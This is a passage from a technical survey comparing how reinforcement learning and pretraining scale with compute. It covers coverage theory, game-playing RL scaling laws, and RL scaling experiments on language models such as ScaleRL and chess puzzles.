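The same paper constructs two-step tasks that are far harder to learn from outcomes alone than from step rewards. Their rewards depend on d features. An algorithm that sees step rewards can learn them to a given accuracy in about d² attempts, while every algorithm that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in d. So even a very short task can be hard to learn from outcomes if its reward is complicated enough.

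### Finding the first success

If the 50-step task instead required every step to be right, a model that gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, would succeed with probability q⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Whole-task success | Average attempts per success | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 | 8% |
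| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 | nearly 100% |

At a reliability of 0.5, RL has nothing to learn from. Even 5.3 million attempts, as many as in DeepSeek's first run, would have only about a one in 200 million chance of including a success. At 0.9, most groups of 16 attempts still contain no successes, but some contain at least one, so training can begin. Training then speeds up, because raising reliability from 0.9 to 0.95 makes success 15 times more common. At 0.99, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

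Prediction improves the reliability of each step, which is what matters over long tasks. The average surprisal of a correct step is 1 bit at a reliability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 0.014 bits at 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.14 bits per step, but it makes success over 50 steps 117 times more likely. A model can make this improvement by learning to predict recorded solutions, without ever having completed the task itself.

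Real tasks are usually more forgiving than the example, because a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back, and many problems have more than one solution. The chess puzzles that Shen and colleagues used are closer to the example, because the model earns a reward only if every move matches the solution. In their experiments, RL improved weakly pretrained models only a little, and a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher pass@1 after RL. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on maths.

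### What a base model must already know

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this intuition into theorems. They start from a base model π_ref and define a target policy π\*, which earns the most reward after a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the target favours any answer more than the base model does:

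$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The coefficient is roughly the number of answers you would have to draw from the base model to get a good one. If the target always gave the one correct answer to the 50-step task, the coefficient would be about 10¹⁵ for a base model with a per-step reliability of 0.5, 194 at 0.9 and 1.7 at 0.99.

The theorems separate two costs, the number of answers that someone has to grade and the number that the model has to generate. Good coverage isn't necessary to keep grading cheap. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can manage with a number of grades that depends on how complicated the reward is and not on C_cov. But there are tasks on which no algorithm can avoid generating many answers, unless it grades a sizeable share of all possible ones:

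$$n_{\text{generated}}\gtrsim\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The proof uses a problem with a single good answer among a great many others. The learner can search the space of policies, which takes exponentially long, or sample from the base model until the answer appears.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many answers from the base model but requests grades only for those that differ in some new way from the ones already graded. It then fits a reward model to the grades and uses that model to choose among further samples. The number of grades it needs doesn't depend on coverage, and the number of answers it generates is polynomial in C_cov.

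This saves a lot when grades are expensive, such as when people provide them. It matters less with verifiable rewards, since running a test suite usually takes little compute compared with generating a long answer. For this kind of RL, the compute used for generation is what matters, and according to the theory, it depends on the base model.

A second algorithm may avoid the exponential growth in work, because the work it needs depends on the factor for each step rather than the factor for the whole answer. At a reliability of 0.5, the target gives the right action at each step only twice the probability that the base model does, even though the factor for the whole answer is 2⁵⁰. The algorithm restarts from partial answers and learns the last step first, then works backwards. What it learns from one partial answer must carry over to others, which the theorem guarantees by assuming that the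 best policy has a simple mathematical form. Both algorithms apply only to models in which training adjusts a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Foster and colleagues call the extension to general networks perhaps the most important question they leave open.

### Why prediction provides coverage

That leaves the question of why a model trained only to predict text should cover good answers at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues study this with a finer measure than the coverage coefficient. Let π_D be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the trained model. The coverage profile is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare:

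$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

A low value is provably both necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. The proof assumes that the data contain good answers to the task reasonably often.

Low loss guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is very weak for long answers. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.01 nats per token above the best possible (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Over 1,000 tokens the excess is 10 nats, and by the standard bound, getting the failure rate down to 10% could take about 10⁴³ samples. Models do far better than that. Loss averages over all answers, so a few answers that the model gives almost no probability can dominate it. If a rare answer never appears in the training data and the model gives it a probability of zero, the expected loss is infinite,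 even though the model fails to cover only that answer.

The main theorem shows that this holds generally. If the model family can represent the data exactly, the best-fitting model needs fewer training examples to achieve good coverage than to achieve low loss. For a simple linear family with d parameters and n training examples, the coverage profile shrinks roughly as d/n and depends only logarithmically on the length of the answer. In the same family, the excess loss over a whole answer can be as large as T/(4n), where T is the answer's length. Consistent with the theory, an experiment on a graph-reasoning task found that excess loss grew with the length of the problem but coverage did not.

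The model with the lowest loss isn't always the best starting point for RL. In the graph experiment, loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success with many samples. Plain stochastic gradient descent can provably make coverage depend on length again, and rescaling each gradient to a standard size provably prevents this.

Coverage is necessary for best-of-N, which samples from a fixed model, but Chen, Huang and colleagues say the minimal conditions for RL are unknown. RL changes the model as it trains, so practice on easier tasks can give it coverage that the base model lacked on harder ones. AlphaZero began with almost no coverage of strong play, but self-play gave it increasingly strong opponents to learn from. A 50-step task graded only pass or fail at the end offers no such progression unless developers create one or prediction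 has already taught the model most of the steps.

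## Scaling experiments with reinforcement learning from scratch

The theorems show what can make RL slow, but not how quickly a real agent improves with more compute. To measure that, researchers train many agents with different amounts of compute and fit a curve to the results. The results are easiest to interpret when the agents start from random weights, because none of their skill comes from pretraining. Most of these agents play games.

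### The laws for pretraining

Scaling laws for language models set the standard of comparison. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that test loss L falls as a power of training compute C, provided that the model size suits the budget and the data don't run short:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The loss falls slowly, but the trend was so regular that developers could predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

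In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 nats per token is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor. Training compute is roughly 6ND. If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the sum of the last two terms falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, only 0.25 above the 1.69 minimum. Ten times the compute would remove about 30% of that excess, which is only 4% of the total loss.

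The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50, which means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. They traced the difference mainly to how the learning rate changed during training. Tuning details can therefore change an exponent a lot even in self-supervised prediction, where runs are less noisy than in RL.

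### Board games

Board games have a natural scale of ability. The Elo system, familiar from chess, rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated Δ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents learned using AlphaZero, in which a network plays against itself with the help of a tree search. Between random and perfect play, the best Elo rating achieved rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games.

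Jones also varied the task's difficulty by using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each step up in size required seven times as much compute for perfect play and four times as much to improve on random play at all. A single slope fitted every board, so a harder game shifted the curve of performance against compute to the right without making it flatter. Fits to the small boards also predicted performance on the larger ones well.

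In Hex, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search during play. RL is much less effective at replacing inference compute in Ord's estimate for OpenAI's reasoning models, which implies that 100 times more RL replaces only ten times more inference compute.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. They express it as a power law in playing strength γ, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. An Elo rating is then 400 log₁₀ γ, and a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute becomes

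$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{Elo gained per tenfold compute}}{400}$$

The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per tenfold compute. The trend broke only when agents came close to perfect play, which is a limit set by the game rather than by RL. Jones's results for Hex give an exponent of about 1.3 on the same scale. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the gap. They left nearly all training settings at their defaults and increased only the width of their networks, while Jones also increased depth. The two studies used the same algorithm on fairly similar games, yet their exponents differ by more than a factor of two, so it makes little sense to talk about a single scaling exponent for RL.

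*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) offers a reason these curves resemble those of language models. The games AlphaZero agents generate follow Zipf's law, as words do, with a few items very common and most rare. If a model learns the common cases first and the rarer ones as it grows, it will improve along a power law in either domain.

Self-play is also the most favourable case for RL, because the opponent improves along with the learner. Most tasks don't adjust themselves like this.

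### Using compute itself as the score

Performance in single-player games is usually measured by average return, where return is the total reward in one game. Return can rise very unevenly with skill. In the shooting game Starpilot, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 doesn't take much more.

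Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced return with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that a model of any size in the same family would need to reach that return. They found that intrinsic performance I depends smoothly on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the environment E:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{q}$$

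The other symbols are fitted constants. This formula closely resembles the ones for pretraining, but it can't be used to tell whether RL has worse returns to compute. Intrinsic performance is defined to equal compute at the best model size for each budget, so ten times the compute always gives ten times the intrinsic performance, even in a game where the extra compute adds almost nothing to the agent's return.

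The formula can show how to divide a budget, however. The best model size grows as

$$N \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}$$

and the exponent came to between 0.40 and 0.65 in three arcade-style games and about 0.76 in a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. These values span the 0.50 and 0.73 for language. Hilton and colleagues thought that careful measurement might bring every domain to about 0.5, but regarded their own data as inconclusive.

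The coefficients differed far more. For a budget of about 10¹⁸ operations, the fitted formulas give an optimal size of roughly 800,000 parameters for the Dota 2 network and roughly 85 million for the language model. Because the Dota 2 network is about 100 times smaller at the same compute, it needs far more data for its size than the language model does.

### Does a longer horizon flatten the curve?

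Hilton and colleagues suspected that RL needs more experience because its tasks have longer horizons, and built an experiment to isolate the effect. An agent labels one handwritten digit at each step and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right. The digits are independent, so only the latest action deserves credit. The researchers then made the algorithm spread credit for each reward over earlier actions as well, across a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. They derived an approximate formula for the variance of the gradient:

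$$\text{variance} \approx \Sigma + \Pi\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right)$$

Σ is the noise in the task itself, and Π is the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1, the second term is zero. At long horizons, the variance grows in proportion to h, and an agent can compensate with proportionally more samples. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy did grow roughly as a constant plus a multiple of h, though the fit was poorer for short horizons and large models.

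Once h is large, doubling it therefore doubles the training needed to reach any given accuracy, which shifts the scaling curve to the right without changing its slope. The fitted curves for model size became shallower at longer horizons, but Hilton and colleagues think this is because the larger models hadn't trained for long enough.

The experiment doesn't test exploration, because the agent sees the same stream of digits whatever it does. It also keeps the horizon fixed during training, so it doesn't rule out a flatter curve for language models whose rollouts get longer as they improve.

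### The cost in experience

A person can score around 20 points in Starpilot after a few games. Extrapolating to an infinitely wide network, Hilton and colleagues estimate that RL would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, about 10,000 times as many as a person. Part of that gap exists because the agent must learn to see, which people can already do. For Dota 2, where the agent receives structured data instead of an image, they roughly estimate that RL needs 100 to 1,000 times as many interactions as a person.

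OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, is the best-known example of how much compute and gameplay this kind of training can require. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training ran for 180 days spread over ten months, and the system processed about two million frames of self-play every two seconds. Over the whole run, this amounts to well over 10,000 years of play at the game's normal speed.

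Much of the compute went to development, because the team kept changing the game version, the inputs and the network during training. A new agent trained with the final setup for 150 petaflop/s-days beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

The experience also had to be fresh. In small-scale tests, using each sample two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. Training on data only a few minutes old also slowed learning significantly. A text corpus doesn't go stale in this way, so a developer can collect it once and use it to pretrain many models.

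Long games were less of an obstacle than one might expect. A match involves about 20,000 actions, yet a skilled agent improved further when the researchers lengthened the period over which it valued future rewards from three minutes to between six and twelve. However, the agent was rewarded during the match as well as for the final result, for instance for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues describe these extra rewards as important for successful training.

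### Trading data against compute

Value-based methods such as Q-learning can reuse old experience, which matters when interactions are expensive, as they are for physical robots. These methods have a reputation for scaling erratically. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenge it with experiments on 12 simulated control tasks. Their main variable is σ, the number of training updates per new piece of data. The amount of data needed to reach a chosen return J follows

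$$D_J(\sigma) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{a}$$

where D_min, a and b are fitted constants. An agent that makes more updates needs less new data but usually more compute. Fits to part of the range predicted settings that the researchers had held out.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, add a term for model size:

$$D_J(\sigma,N) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

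The average error was 10.0% on the settings used for fitting and 18.0% for extrapolation to new ones. The best way to spend extra compute was to increase both model size and the number of updates. Agents that increased only the number of updates needed 26% more data to reach the target, and agents that increased only model size needed 11% more.

This formula has the same form as Hoffmann's, with a floor and two shrinking terms, but it describes the data needed to reach a known score. Fu and colleagues didn't try to predict how high the score would go, because they regard return as too arbitrary and uneven for a general law. "Predictable" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in pretraining.

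They also found one way small networks can make RL look worse than it is. Larger batches of data reduced a small network's error on its training data but raised it on held-out data, which didn't happen with a large network. Q-learning trains a network towards targets that it partly generates itself, so the researchers tested whether the targets caused the problem. They trained a second network purely to fit the first one's targets. When the first network was small, even a large second network did badly. A small network apparently generates poor targets, and a larger batch makes it follow them more closely.

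Both studies used small models on simulated control tasks. They don't show that the laws hold for the long-horizon problems where Park and colleagues saw Q-learning fail, or for networks that lose the ability to fit new targets late in training.

### A forecast at 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of prediction. They trained agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. The agents played Starpilot and also Craftax, which is an open-ended game of exploration and combat.

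They first searched for good training settings at seven budgets between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations. Each search covered seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes. They fitted power laws to the best settings and used those laws to configure the next runs. At each of six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, they trained networks of different widths, with ten random seeds per width, and found the best network size, measured in compute per frame of the game. The best size grew as a power of the budget, with exponents of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, so the amount of experience should grow slightly faster than the network as the budget increases.

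To give each agent an Elo rating, the researchers ran all the agents on the same set of game instances. For each pair, the agent with the higher return on an instance won that "match", and equal returns counted as a draw. A random policy had a rating of zero. They fitted straight lines to the results up to 10¹⁷ operations:

$$\text{Elo}_{\text{Starpilot}} = 241\log_{10}C - 3186, \qquad \text{Elo}_{\text{Craftax}} = 224\log_{10}C - 1987$$

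Then they checked the lines against much larger runs.

| | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, actual | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the fitted compute | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 100 times the fitted compute | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 points corresponds to about 11 percentage points in the win rate, so the forecasts at 100 times the compute were reasonably good, though both were too high. The figures at ten times the compute are for the best model size, while at 100 times the researchers trained only the size that their law recommended. If we compare the recommended sizes at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax, while the lines predict 241 and 224. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten, or the recommended settings may have drifted away from the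 best ones, but one tenfold step isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The largest Craftax agents reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but they used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues aimed to use compute efficiently rather than data, so the record is weak evidence about RL's sample efficiency.

Craftax also produced an exception to the usual rule that larger budgets favour larger models. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, then won again at 10¹⁵. The probable cause is that the way down from the first level is already open, whereas on most levels an agent must defeat eight enemies to unlock it. Agents learned to fight first because fighting is easier than finding the dungeon below, then stopped fighting once they found it. Replacing one skill with another needs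 no extra capacity, so the smaller network had the advantage of training on more frames for the same compute.

Zheng and colleagues connect this to "ray interference", in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They argue that not every RL environment has a scaling law, because the shape of the curve depends on how the environment's rewards interact with what the agent has already learned. The task in which all 50 steps must be right is an extreme case, since an agent would show no improvement over most of the range as its budget grew, and then improve suddenly. This problem affects pretraining less because its data are fixed.

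### Deeper networks with a different objective

RL networks are usually much smaller than language models, typically two to five layers deep for tasks in which the agent directly receives data about its position and surroundings. One explanation is that sparse rewards can't train a large network. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) shows that the training objective matters too. The paper uses contrastive RL, in which an agent learns to reach goals without demonstrations, in simulated mazes and robotics tasks.

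The agent has a critic, a network that scores how well an action in the current state leads towards a goal. Training gives the critic a state s, an action a and several possible future states. One of these, gᵢ, really did come later in the same attempt, and the others come from different attempts. The critic learns to pick out the real one by minimising

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

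where f is the critic's score. This is a cross-entropy loss, like the loss for next-token prediction, and the right answer comes from the data. Even an attempt that misses its goal provides a target, because it ended up somewhere. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

Increasing network depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times on robotic manipulation, more than 20 times on long mazes and more than 50 times on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walked, and one with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall. Performance in one humanoid maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network had to stay at 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper.

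Standard methods that learn value estimates from later value estimates gained nothing from more than four layers on the same tasks. Because the environments hadn't changed, the tasks alone can't explain why RL networks had stayed small. Value-based methods can still benefit from larger networks, since Fu and colleagues got substantial gains from wider ones.

The gains from depth depended on the training data as well as the objective. Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on experience that a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. In preliminary tests on fixed datasets, extra depth brought little benefit. So a deep network helped partly because it explored better and found more useful experience to learn from, which a model can't do when its dataset is fixed.

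### Why the exponents don't settle the question

It is tempting to line up the results and see which method improves faster.

| Task | Score | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, 2020 law | Loss | 11% lower |
| Language modelling, 2022 law | Loss above the floor | About 30% lower |
| Hex | Elo | About 500 points higher |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Elo | About 220 points higher |
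| CoinRun | Odds of failure | 60% to 67% lower |
| Starpilot | Elo from simulated matches | 241 points higher |
| Craftax | Elo from simulated matches | 224 points higher |

CoinRun is an arcade-style game that an agent either passes or fails. Hilton and colleagues found that the odds of failure fell with exponents of 0.40 and 0.48 in its two difficulty modes, eight to ten times the exponent in Kaplan's law. This doesn't make RL eight times better than prediction, because loss averages over every token, including many that hardly matter, and a small improvement in loss can have large effects. In the 50-step example, a reduction of 0.14 bits per step made success 117 times more likely.

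Elo has a different problem, because it depends on how consistently one agent beats another and not on how much better it is. Suppose one Starpilot agent scores 31 on every level and another scores 30. The first wins every match, so the gap in their ratings has no upper limit, although they play almost equally well. If luck gave each score a standard deviation of ten points, the same average difference would produce a gap of only about 20 rating points. Return depends just as much on choices that have nothing to do with learning. If the bonus for finishing a Starpilot level had been 100 points instead of ten, the same agents would have produced a curve with a different shape.

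Two measures of performance can give different results even within one game. Neumann and Gros measured their networks' loss on positions that a game-solving program had labelled, but this loss predicted playing strength poorly. To compare how fast RL and prediction improve, researchers would have to train models both ways on the same task and judge them by the same score.

The exponents for model size are easier to compare, since they all relate the size of a network to its training compute. They range from about 0.4 to 0.8 for RL and from 0.5 to 0.73 for language, so RL doesn't seem to need an unusual balance between larger networks and more data. But these exponents don't measure how much a larger budget improves performance.

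## Scaling experiments with reinforcement learning on language models

When RL starts from a pretrained language model, the results depend partly on what the model has already learned from prediction. Researchers can keep the base model fixed and measure how much RL improves it. They can also vary both stages of training and look for the best split of compute between them. Because both stages then affect the same score, this comes much closer to a direct comparison of RL and prediction, which experiments on game-playing agents can't provide.

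### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL improves a fixed model. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held out, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the average pass rate R to the compute C spent on RL:

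$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

Suppose that B is 1 and that RL can raise a model's pass rate from 20% to a ceiling of 60%. At C_mid, the model has made half the gain and passes 40% of the time. With ten times that compute, it has made 91% of the gain and passes 56% of the time, and with a hundred times, 99% and 59.6%. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the next adds about three. A higher B makes the rise steeper. Going from 9% to 91% of the gain takes a hundredfold increase in compute when B is 1, but a tenfold increase when B is 2.

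The team combined the best training choices it found into a recipe called ScaleRL. With standard settings, its performance curve had a steepness exponent B of 1.92, so most of the improvement in a run came within about a tenfold increase in compute.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 hours. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. According to the formula, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half mainly tested whether the pass rate would level off as predicted.

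That was still a real test, because other formulas predicted different ceilings. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 1.0. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law predicted 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still predicted 0.645. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

### Which choices move the ceiling

Part of the ceiling came from implementation details unrelated to how much a model can learn from a reward. In large RL runs, one group of GPUs generates rollouts and another updates the weights. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training loss depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues had both groups compute the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, the fitted ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

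The loss function also mattered. Rollouts usually come from a slightly older version of the model, and training has to correct for the difference. Under DAPO, a common method, a token can stop contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far from its old value. CISPO, MiniMax's alternative, limits the weight of such a token but keeps it in the update. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. Changing DAPO's cut-off also moved its ceiling.

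The researchers then varied the scale of the ScaleRL runs.

| Setting | Ceiling A | C_mid, in GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 14,000-token rollouts, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each made the model take more than four times as long to reach the midpoint, but both raised the final pass rate. A developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both changes. The larger model surpassed the 8B model's best performance with a sixth as much RL compute.

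Other choices mainly changed how much compute the model needed to approach its ceiling. For example, sending new weights to the generating GPUs as soon as they were ready, instead of alternating between generation and training, reduced the compute needed and left the ceiling nearly unchanged. The methods used to average the loss and normalise advantages also had little effect on the ceiling.

The two kinds of choice are not sharply distinct. In three repeats of the same run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. When they took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, every ceiling stayed within that margin, even when they undid the precision fix or went back to DAPO. Several of the changes had apparently fixed some of the same weaknesses. The precision fix still helped the larger model.

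### Does a ceiling mean that RL scales worse?

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve of pass rate against compute has to flatten eventually. If a model starts at zero and the ceiling is 1, the ScaleRL formula can be rearranged to

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

The odds of success then grow as a power of compute without limit, as playing strength did in Connect Four. The S-shape appears only because we plot the pass rate instead of the odds. Benchmark accuracy behaves similarly outside RL, and Khatri and colleagues cite earlier studies that fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy of language models in general. A fair comparison would compare accuracy after RL with accuracy after more pretraining, not with pretraining loss.

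A ceiling of 0.61 or 0.71 is more worrying than the flattening, since it means that some problems stay out of reach however long the run lasts. Pretraining also has a limit if the model stays the same size. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 1.86 nats per token even with unlimited data, because its limited size adds 0.17 to the loss. Pretraining curves look open-ended because developers enlarge the model and the dataset together. Each ScaleRL curve comes from training a model of fixed size on the same problems many times, which is like pretraining one model for longer and longer on one small corpus.

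A single RL run uses up its potential quickly, which does count against RL. Once a run is well past its midpoint, more compute brings almost no improvement, and further progress requires a larger model, longer rollouts, larger batches or more problems. The experiments show that the first three raise the performance ceiling, but they include only two or three settings of each, too few to show how fast it rises. Khatri and colleagues leave a scaling law across model size, pretraining compute and RL data to future work.

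### Larger models, repeated problems and more rollouts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, provide more evidence on model size. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. For a model of size N, they found that the failure rate F on held-out problems falls as a power of RL compute, with an exponent that depends on the size:

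$$F \propto C^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Fitting the base models of up to 32 billion parameters gives a K_max of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion. These values imply an exponent of 0.044 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.122 for a 72-billion-parameter model. Increasing RL compute tenfold therefore removes about 10% of the smaller model's failures and 25% of the larger model's. The prediction for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched its training curve.

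A better base model therefore makes RL's scaling curve steeper as well as raising its starting point. Model size may not be the only cause, because larger models in a family also receive more pretraining compute. Tan and colleagues conclude that the exponent levels off as models grow, but only one of their Qwen models is larger than 32 billion parameters, and their estimates of N₀ range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion. Their power law also doesn't show that RL has no ceiling, because an S-shaped curve that includes a limit, which they report in an appendix, fits the same results well.

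The study is also relevant to the shortage of verifiable tasks. The researchers kept the total number of training examples the same while drawing them from progressively smaller sets of problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, so a limited set can support much more training than its size suggests, but repeating each one 100 times caused overfitting. Training on maths improved scores on maths tests from school level to AIME but barely affected programming and science, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

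Developers also have to decide how to spend compute within an RL run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the total number of rollouts C into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Researchers used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three starting models to find the best way to split each compute budget among the number of problems per batch (B_p), rollouts per problem (n) and updates (M). With small values of n, performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while with larger values it kept improving for longer. The best n therefore rose with the budget, up to 512 on a set of fairly easy problems, where increasing it to 2,048 brought no further benefit. The number of problems per batch mattered much less.

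More rollouts help partly because they are more likely to include rare successes. At a pass rate of 1%, most groups of 16 rollouts contain no success, but 99.4% of groups of 512 contain at least one. On hard problems, larger groups mainly increased the number the model solved at least once in four attempts. On easy problems, they mainly increased the number it solved all four times.

On hard problems, however, the best n was smaller, because very large groups used much of the compute on problems that the model still never solved. Cheng and colleagues found that it was better to update more often on the problems where some attempts already succeeded.

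Larger groups also reduced interference between problems. The model initially solved each problem in the easy set 30% to 60% of the time, but after training it almost never solved some of them. Learning to solve some problems had apparently made it worse at others, as happened in Craftax when agents gave up fighting. With more rollouts per problem, the gains were more even.

These results suggest that a ceiling measured with one value of n may be too low. ScaleRL's standard runs used 16 rollouts per problem. Khatri and colleagues tried values from 8 to 32 and saw little difference, but they kept the total batch fixed and didn't test anything close to 512. The number of training problems also limits how large n can usefully be. When Cheng and colleagues cut their training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best n stopped rising at 256, and larger values led to overfitting.

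### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

None of these experiments varies the amount of pretraining on its own, so they don't show whether the next unit of compute should go to prediction or to RL. Shen and colleagues chose chess because it takes little enough compute that they could vary both pretraining and RL. Four tokens describe a move and the vocabulary has only 81 tokens, so even tiny models can learn to play.

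The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games. They then used SFT to teach the models to reason without words, by listing possible continuations of the game and ending with the line that a chess engine judged best. Finally, they used RL to reward the models for solving puzzles, starting from 36 pretrained checkpoints that covered four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters.

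To compare the stages, they estimated the arithmetic operations in each. A pretraining token takes about 6 operations per parameter. A rollout token takes about 10, of which 2 generate it, 2 compare the model with a reference copy and 6 update the weights.

Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rising part of each curve. They combined the lines into a joint law for pass@1:

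$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}\right)$$

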